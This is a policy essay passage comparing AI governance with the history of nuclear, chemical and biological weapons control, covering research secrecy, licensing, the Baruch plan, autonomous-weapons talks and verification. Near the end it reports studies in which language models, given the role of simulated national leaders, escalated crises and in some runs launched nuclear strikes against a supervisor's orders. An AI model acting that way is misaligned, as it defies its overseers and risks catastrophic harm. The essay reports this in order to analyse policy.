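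The 43 works are not evidence that scholars favour the comparison either, because Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history for insights about AI and excluded those that made no recommendations. Scholars who think the comparison is useless had less reason to write such a work. She also left out works that argue for extending existing law to AI weapons or military decision support, so the review contains less information about the uses that armies have already adopted.

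If AI is a general-purpose technology, its military use is more likely. Armies have fought with the help of railways, telegraphs, radio, aircraft and computers, and it is hard to think of a major general-purpose technology that they left to civilians. The six weapons provide some evidence on whether a state will use a finished weapon at all. That question is already settled for AI as a whole, but it remains open for particular weapons that AI might help to make, such as an engineered germ.

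Fear of retaliation is unlikely to restrain the use of decision-support software the way it restrained the use of gas. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, and both sides in the Second World War could tell whether the other had started using gas. A bomb looks the same whether a person or a program proposed the target, so the enemy may never learn that software was involved, and would probably respond to the bombing either way. An attack with a new disease would be more visible, but the attacker might hope to pass it off as a natural outbreak, and a terrorist group may not care about retaliation.

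Chlorine is in some ways a better comparison for commercial AI than the atomic bomb, which was almost finished too late for use in the Second World War. Like chlorine, commercial AI will usually be on sale before a war begins, so armies are unlikely to get it too late to use it.

The military adoption of AI also lacks the single decision that made restraint possible in other cases. Somebody had to order the first gas attack, and in 1944 German officers could advise against using gas or refuse to use it. Even the atomic bomb, which officials approved in many small steps, needed a written order before a crew could drop it. The US military adopted Maven a few functions and units at a time. A commander still approves each strike, but he doesn't decide whether the army should use AI to choose targets.

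## Controlling research before it is applied

No single decision brought AI into military use, so people who want to prevent such uses may do better to act earlier, on the research. Scientists can withhold their results, governments can classify them, and funders can attach conditions to their money or take charge of the project. Biologists postponed recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, while physicists who worried about fission in 1939 continued their experiments but tried to keep German scientists from reading the results.

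### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that now argues for a halt to advanced AI development. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of her findings, it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military, and the patent achieved neither. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein favours the second explanation.

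When news of fission spread in January 1939, Szilard decided to ask Fermi and Joliot to keep quiet about chain reactions. According to Ord, a bad cold delayed him, and within about a week Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer had each thought of chain reactions independently. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the physicists' dilemma over a discovery that might transform industry but also revolutionise warfare. Leading American and British physicists agreed to hold back their results. Niels Bohr helped the campaign, although he believed science should be open.

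Joliot refused, apparently because the American journal *Physical Review* had published one letter sent in before all the Americans joined the agreement, according to Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Ord suspects that Joliot simply wanted to publish his own hard-won discoveries.

Joliot's team published its results in *Nature* in March and April 1939. The April article reported about 3.5 new neutrons per fission. The accepted average is now 2.5, but either figure is enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started its project. Grace concluded that Joliot's publication caused several powers to begin weapons programmes. The publication may well have determined when they began, but three physicists had seen the possibility within days of hearing about fission, so his silence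 would probably have delayed the programmes by only a few months.

Publication continued freely for about another year. In February 1940 Szilard sent a manuscript to John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. In the covering letter, Szilard (1940) explained that the government had shown some interest in the subject for national defence, and suggested inquiring in Washington. That April the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium at the end of the year, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021). So little open research remained that the journal began to appear once a month instead of twice, as TIME reported. Tate forwarded a group of withheld papers for publication in March 1946. In a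 letter quoted by APS News (2024), he warned the president of the American Physical Society that the papers might attract criticism.

### What the campaign achieved

Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, at least judging by the odds at the time, but may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Ord gives Szilard more credit, citing two papers he persuaded others to withhold. One was Fermi's measurement showing that graphite worked well in a reactor. The other was a letter of May 1940 in which the physicist Louis Turner explained how to make what we now call plutonium.

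Ord argues that the unpublished graphite result probably kept the Germans dependent on heavy water. But he also reports that Soviet physicists published an accurate graphite measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice it. They might have overlooked Fermi's paper too, had it been published. Withholding Turner's plutonium letter may have mattered even less in Germany, where physicists worked out the same idea by July 1940, two months after Turner. It probably mattered more in the Soviet Union, where nobody had the idea until spies supplied it in 1943.

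The campaign did not try to prevent the military use of fission. Szilard asked physicists not to publish in the same year that he asked Roosevelt for support, and the withheld papers remained available to the Americans who were building the bomb. He would have had to slow his own side's work to keep the bomb out of the war.

His campaign may even have made military control easier. Wellerstein told Grace that between 1939 and 1943 the secrecy began with individuals, spread to the journals, then passed to civilian officials and finally to the army. Most participants expected it to end soon after the war. By 1945, the rules that had grown out of the scientists' own precautions were helping to exclude scientists from discussions of how to use the bomb.

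### How long the atomic secrets lasted

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate. The table, based mostly on Ord's account, lists four of the main discoveries and when Soviet intelligence learned of each.

| Secret | Western breakthrough | Reached the Soviet Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb was practicable | MAUD report, July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
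| Plutonium could be used in a bomb | Theory, May 1940 | March 1943 | 2 years 10 months |
| A reactor could run on natural uranium | Chicago experiment, December 1942 | March 1943 | 3 months |
| Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | Test, July 1945 | October 1945 | 3 months |

Ord puts the usual delay at two months to two years. The delay for plutonium is longer if we count from the theory, but the American team did not isolate the element until early 1941. Historians often estimate that espionage brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. By that estimate, perfect secrecy would have delayed it until 1950 or 1951, instead of 1949.

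Some information got out without spies. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. After the war they compared two editions of the Smyth Report sentence by sentence and found that the second left out a remark about a problem that can stop a reactor. The deletion showed them that the problem was important. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb could work at all. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that many atomic scientists argued afterwards that there was "no secret to be kept". It also describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details.

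Ord infers that an AI project with security as tight as that at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas about as fast as Los Alamos did. Its rivals would then be close behind, so he thinks research on making AI safe cannot wait until just before the most powerful systems arrive. He partly accepts the objection that Soviet intelligence had unusual help. Many of its sources were communists who gave information out of conviction, and the Soviet Union was a wartime ally that officially received American industrial information. On the other hand, a stolen bomb design still required years of work on reactors and separation plants, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

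### Restricted data and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced wartime practices with permanent rules. It created a category called *restricted data*, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to generate power. Information in this category is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a university or private company, unless the government decides to release it. A revised act in 1954 let companies see some of the data so that they could develop nuclear power (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

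Mark and Scher suggest that the law may have helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since only nine states have them and no private group is known to. The difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium probably explains more of this. Restricting data also did not lengthen the United States' lead over the Soviet Union, which tested a fission bomb four years after the United States did. The Soviet Union tested its first device using fusion in 1953, one year after the American one, but Ord notes that most of the energy came from fission and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in 1955. The American lead in fusion weapons was therefore one to three years, although the Soviet programme was also much better established by then.

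The act kept weapons research away from foreign governments and the public, but it did nothing to prevent military use, and the American government continued to build weapons.

A 1917 law allowed the American patent office to keep certain private inventions secret. During the Second World War, the office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, mainly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the idea or patenting it abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, uses this change to trace what happened to the affected inventions and the later work that built on them.

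Gross found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also reduced later invention that built on the secret work and made the secret inventions harder to bring to market. Congress made the system permanent in 1951, and several thousand orders remain in force.

These findings suggest that compulsory secrecy can lead to the military being the first to use an invention that might otherwise have had a civilian use first. The inventor cannot sell a product that would reveal the idea, but the armed forces can still use it. A secrecy order on an AI technique could have the same result.

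### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine whether the United States could classify AI research in the same way. They are mainly concerned that terrorists might misuse powerful systems and that companies might build systems nobody can control. Existing law gives no agency the power to classify such research generally, so Congress would have to pass a new act, which a court might still strike down.

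The main objection rests on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A government order that forbids someone to publish is a *prior restraint*, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To get such an order, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

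The nearest precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether born secrecy is constitutional.

Mark and Scher think the government would find it harder to make this case for AI. In 1979 the judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but the worst dangers of AI were still speculative when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025. If investigators traced a disaster to a published method, the government would have a stronger case, but the method would already be public.

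The government could more easily restrict a finished AI model than a research paper. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won the right to publish an encryption program. That case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law remains unsettled.

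Enforcement would also be difficult. A trial for leaking secrets can reveal more of them, which is one reason prosecutors rarely bring such cases. Anyone can send a research paper across the world in seconds, and people can begin AI work on their own computers.

If a classification law survived all this, it would delay rivals and perhaps terrorists. The military could still read and use the research, but independent scientists could not, so fewer people outside the government could point out dangers. Hatz reports a related warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early nuclear policy, that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. The American discussions of 1945 support this warning, since several of the people working out how to use the bomb did not know what the others had decided.

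### Conditions on funding

A funder can stop an experiment by refusing to pay for it. There is then no result to publish, so no court has to forbid publication. Funding conditions may therefore be stronger than secrecy, but only where the researcher needs the funder's money.

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy on biology experiments that could do serious harm if someone misused them or a microbe escaped. It required institutions and federal funders to review certain experiments with listed agents and toxins, as well as research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

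The day before, President Trump signed an order called *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused that funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The order gave the science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement, which included an outright funding ban, did not come until 2026.

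These rules could prevent a military use by stopping the research it would need. However, they apply only to work that depends on American public money, and a government that wants a weapon can pay for the research itself, as the Soviet Union did.

The 2025 order also called for a strategy to limit dangerous research that receives no federal money, and for new legislation where existing powers were insufficient. In AI, most of the dangerous research is privately funded, so a condition on federal grants would affect university laboratories but few of the companies that build frontier models.

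### Where companies pay for the research

A licence is probably the closest substitute for a grant condition. Mark and Scher discuss a system in which a company would have to show that an AI model was safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling access to it. Aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear power stations already need such approval. Courts would be more likely to accept licensing than a ban on publication if the system had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and required the government to justify each refusal.

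US federal procedures would slow an AI regulator. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions can need 208 days to prepare the request, and the White House budget office can take another 60 to review it. By then, newer models could have made the questions out of date. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from many of these procedures.

A government could also control what companies need for their research. Hatz reviews several proposals to treat advanced chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors treat uranium. The Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, might allow the president to make cloud companies serve approved customers first. But Mark and Scher doubt that it could support a general licensing system, because Congress meant it to increase supplies, not restrict them.

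Finally, the government can set conditions as a customer. The Pentagon did this in 2026, when it required AI companies to permit any lawful use. Its contracts rewarded suppliers for removing restrictions on military use, the opposite of what a research safety policy would try to do. Funders usually set conditions that serve their own aims, so a defence ministry is unlikely to use its contracts to limit military use.

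Licensing would not stop the military from using a technology first unless the law also covered military use. It might even give the military a head start. If officials tested a model for several months before releasing it to the public, government agencies could start using it during that time.

### A national AI project

The government could also run the research itself. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level abilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a version in which the United States would race to build advanced AI and then control its development worldwide.

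Supporters of a national project can argue that dangerous research would be safer in one place. A single project could apply the same safeguards to every model, and it would not need to publish its methods to attract staff or investors. It could also keep powerful models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of such misuse as low under a national project, but high if companies continue with little regulation.

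They nevertheless oppose the project. They rate the risk of war as high, compared with medium under light regulation, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high under either arrangement. These ratings are their own judgements, and both of them work for MIRI, which favours an international halt. But the history of espionage is a separate reason to doubt one of the claimed benefits. Secrets leaked from a desert laboratory in wartime, so they would probably leak from a project that employed thousands of AI engineers.

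A national project could also recreate the conditions that led to the atomic bomb being built before nuclear power stations. It would have a foreign rival, a deadline and a government customer, and secrecy would keep its results from most civilian users. Barnett and Scher write that to succeed, the project would have to, among other things, turn its technical lead into a "decisive advantage over other actors". Managers with that goal would have little reason to develop a medical or commercial product first.

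The project would make restraint easier in one respect, because its leaders would have to decide whether to give each new system to the armed forces, and somebody could refuse at that point. As the atomic bomb shows, the chance to refuse may make little difference if it comes late. A president would need to settle the permitted uses before the project began and let outsiders check that it kept to them.

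An international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would be less likely than a national one to produce weapons first, because it would not serve a single army. But it would be worse at keeping dangerous research secret if it published its results, as CERN does. Putting civilians in charge of a national project would be easier to arrange but might change little. In 1946 Congress moved nuclear weapons development from the army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then developed the hydrogen bomb.

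## Controlling military use of a technology that already exists

Governments can also leave research alone and restrict how armed forces use the results. This approach suits AI because companies do most of the research and armed forces already have the products. Its weakness is that often only the state that accepts a limit can tell whether it has complied.

### International ownership of atomic energy

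In 1946 the United States proposed taking dangerous nuclear work away from every national government, including its own. The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the committee's advisers, who included Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run the separation plants and any reactor big enough to make plutonium in quantity. Nations could still run small research reactors and use isotopes in medicine.

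The advisers did not trust inspection alone. A large reactor can make both electricity and bomb material, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. If the authority alone could own such plants, any nationally owned plant would break the agreement, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so a government that seized those on its own territory would not gain a great lead.

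Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted all states to destroy their bombs first. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested another atomic bomb in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

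Hatz reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. The Soviet leaders had grounds for that belief, because if the plan had collapsed halfway, only the Americans would have known how to build a bomb. But the Soviets had greatly expanded their own programme after Hiroshima, so they might have rejected a fairer plan too.

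Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson for AI. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, because the bomb had shocked them. An AI disaster might create a similar opening, when a detailed plan would be useful. But the better moment for international control of the bomb was 1944, when Bohr approached Roosevelt and nobody yet had a weapon to give up, and the equivalent moment for military AI has passed.

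International ownership is also a poor fit for AI. In 1946, civilians needed little from nuclear technology beyond isotopes, so the authority could have taken over the dangerous plants without disturbing much else. An authority that owned the largest data centres would run much of the world's ordinary computing. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the later, more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. They see no comparable shared interest in AI yet.

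### The talks on autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiaries.

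One of those protocols, adopted in 1995, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had brought them into general use. This is an encouraging precedent, but few commanders thought they needed such lasers, whereas several armies are already fighting with increasingly autonomous drones.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A draft by the group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would bar states from making, acquiring or stockpiling autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. States could keep only the few they needed for training and developing countermeasures.

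The experts adopted a weaker version in early September 2026. It still defines the weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the experts removed all references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability. Turkey then stated for the record, according to a UN transcript, that the passages on human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

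Removing design and development from the rules leaves researchers free and puts most of the responsibility on the commander. That is reasonable only if the commander can foresee what the weapon will do, which depends largely on how engineers designed it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly told the negotiators that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable and reliable.

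In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). India did not vote against it, although a group that funds work on the issue called India one of the key opponents of negotiations (quoted in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

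The vote did not bind the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026), but any of the 128 parties can block a decision because all of them have to agree. Some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

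The experts now have two more years to develop an agreement. They may recommend a binding protocol, but the parties are not obliged to accept one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the decision a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The decision is progress compared with ten years of discussion, but armies can buy and use the weapons while the experts work.

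The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already apply, so whoever orders an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. But these duties depend on somebody judging the situation at the time, and the designers of an autonomous weapon make part of that judgement months earlier, without seeing the battlefield.

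The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a more specific rule. In a working paper for the experts' last session, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). Soldiers could apply this rule more easily than a general duty to obey the law. It would resemble the Geneva Protocol's simple ban on gas, which left little room for argument about what counted as a violation.

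Even the ICRC's treaty would not cover most of the military AI in use today. Maven and Lavender propose targets for a person to approve, so they are not autonomous weapons, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. Ukrainian drones that follow a target a pilot has marked probably fall outside the definition too. An army could also add a token approval step to a more autonomous weapon and claim that a human had selected the target.

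The Hague declaration of 1899 had a similar weakness. It banned projectiles that spread gas, and in 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders. In both cases the diplomats defined a weapon by one feature, and an army could get much the same military effect with a weapon that lacked that feature.

Some observers have suggested negotiating outside the convention, where the opponents would have no veto. States did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could restrain its members and perhaps embarrass other states, but members might leave if they felt threatened by a neighbour that had never joined.

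Britain's proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone may be a better model, because both superpowers eventually accepted the narrower scope. Similarly, a ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people might have a better chance than rules for every autonomous system. The comparison is limited because American officials thought germ weapons had little military value, and hardly anyone thinks that about autonomous drones.

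### Declarations on responsible use

Governments have also signed voluntary declarations on military AI, which cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. Most came from international summits on responsible military use of AI.

| Date | Declaration | Support | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited |
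| 2023 | US political declaration | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China and Russia |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| February 2026 | Principles for military AI, A Coruña | 35 of the 85 countries attending | United States and China |

Support among the major military powers has shrunk, although the commitments are mild. Signatories promise measures such as human responsibility, testing and training. These commitments can help a defence ministry that already wants to be careful, but they do not require anyone to give up a particular use.

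Roosevelt's public promise in 1943 not to use gas first was also voluntary, and the United States kept it. But it covered a single act that an enemy would have noticed at once, and Roosevelt backed it with a threat to retaliate. An enemy can't easily tell whether an army has tested its software properly, so the success of Roosevelt's promise gives little reason to expect the summit declarations to work as well.

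In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is narrower and closer to Roosevelt's. Neither country could check that the other was complying, but both would suffer if a machine started a nuclear war by mistake.

Experiments summarised by Fujimoto and Benz support their concern. In simulated crises, researchers gave five language models the role of national leaders, and all five tended to escalate, with a few runs ending in nuclear attacks. A later study of 12 models found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were artificial scenarios with models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how a current model would behave in a real command centre. But the results give both governments a selfish reason to keep the promise, which may be more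 reliable than a general wish to be responsible.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can often measure what a nuclear treaty limits. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, give an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. Experts on both sides could check the reading themselves.

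There is no such measurement for AI. Two identical drones may differ only in whether the program waits for a person's approval, and a technician could install the other version after the inspectors had left. Reading the model's weights would not show whether the drone waits for approval. Researchers are developing methods to work out what goes on inside these models, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods are not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Governments would also hesitate to show an enemy their targeting software, because the enemy might learn how to deceive it.

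The Soviet germ programme is probably a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are, because Biopreparat could hide its weapons work behind real medicines. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Military AI work could be hidden in a similar way, which is discouraging. The United States accepted the convention without verification because it saw little to lose if others cheated, but it would have far more to lose if others cheated on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

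In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check attacks afterwards, in which armed machines would keep a sealed record of the operator's commands. The state would publish a short code calculated from each record. The code would reveal nothing about the record's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask to see the record and compare it with the code. This would protect military secrets until there was a reason to look. However, it would work only if a state put the recorder in all its weapons, and a record of a command does not show whether the operator had time to think.

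Klyman and Piliero would rather limit behaviour that the other side can observe. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. Any captain could see when another ship came too close, whatever equipment it carried. States could similarly keep autonomous weapons away from a disputed border, or warn each other before testing them nearby. The method is much less useful for target selection, which happens inside a headquarters, where the other side can't observe it.

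Klyman and Piliero also cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The American government later accused China of breaking it. A pledge about behaviour can last longer than a rule about technology, but the parties still need a way to find out who has broken it.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They discuss *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Governments could describe how they test military AI or tell each other about accidents. Such measures would not stop any use, but they could prevent a war that starts because one side mistakes a software fault for an attack. After the accident at Bari, for example, the Allies repeated that they would not use gas first, which probably made Germany less likely to misread what had happened.

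Other proposals rely on counting advanced chips, which inspectors could do in much the same way that they weigh uranium. The count might show who can train a frontier model, but not whether an army uses the model to choose targets. It would also miss the image-recognition program in an attack drone, which runs on a small computer that anyone can buy.

### Defence exemptions in AI law

Europe's two main AI laws exempt military uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, adopted an AI convention the same year. The convention excludes national defence altogether and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international human rights law.

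The legislators had legal reasons for both exemptions. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its remit. The AI Act's preamble adds that international law is the better framework for AI that uses lethal force. This makes some sense because the Act is largely a product safety law, and checking whether a system might injure people is not a useful test for weapons designed to do so.

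That argument covers weapons but not an army's other uses of AI. Soldiers use the same kinds of software as civilians to choose recruits or plan transport, and the ordinary rules on accuracy and discrimination would make sense for those uses. The lawmakers could have exempted only combat and kept administrative uses under the AI Act. They also relied on international law to fill the gap, but the Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons and have not produced a binding rule. A decision-support system built solely for a European army is therefore subject to neither the AI Act nor any treaty specific to such systems.

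The exemption depends on a system's purpose, so a company that sells the same system to hospitals and to the army still has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian sales. But a separate version made only for defence customers, as Claude Gov was in the United States, would be exempt. This gives companies a reason to make separate military versions, which civilian regulators might never see.

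Japan's germ attacks, which no civilian minister had to approve, show what can happen when armed forces answer only to themselves. The comparison holds only in part because European armies answer to civilian ministers and parliaments. The exemptions remove an expert regulator but leave that political control in place. However, ministers and members of parliament can exercise it only if they learn what the software does, and neither law requires the army to tell them.

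### Rules inside the armed forces

A military can restrict its own use of a technology faster than diplomats can write a treaty. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive required designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials had to approve most such weapons before development and again before soldiers received them. Some defences against incoming missiles were exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence could waive the approval in urgent cases.

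The second approval is valuable because it requires somebody to make a decision, a step that was missing when the military adopted Maven piece by piece. But the directive covered weapons and largely left out software that only recommends targets. The rules also became more important in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Once suppliers accept that wording, nearly all the remaining limits come from the law and from the department's own policies, which a defence secretary can change.

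Legal review of new weapons is a second internal check. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. The article also covers a new "means or method of warfare", and states disagree on whether this includes a program that proposes targets.

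Germany had no such procedure in 1915. Falkenhayn, who wanted a weapon that would break the deadlock, apparently studied the law on gas himself. A modern review is better because a trained lawyer conducts it, but that lawyer usually works for the defence ministry that wants the weapon, and the public seldom sees the result. AI is also harder to review in practice because each review covers one version of a weapon, and companies replace their models several times a year. If the lawyers have to start again after every update, they will either delay the software or approve it without looking closely.

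The atomic bomb shows the danger of approving attacks in advance and the value of requiring a new decision each time. The order of 25 July 1945 covered Nagasaki as well as Hiroshima, but Marshall then required the president's express authority for the next bomb, and presidents have kept that power over nuclear weapons ever since. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon similarly approves an attack in advance, but the weapon has no crew who could turn back, as the crew over Nagasaki could have.

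Marshall's rule worked because there was only one more bomb to decide about, and it would not be ready for a week. In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. No president could examine each target, and even a large staff would have little time for each. If commanders want a person to make a real decision about every target, they will have to attack fewer targets or assign many more people to check them.
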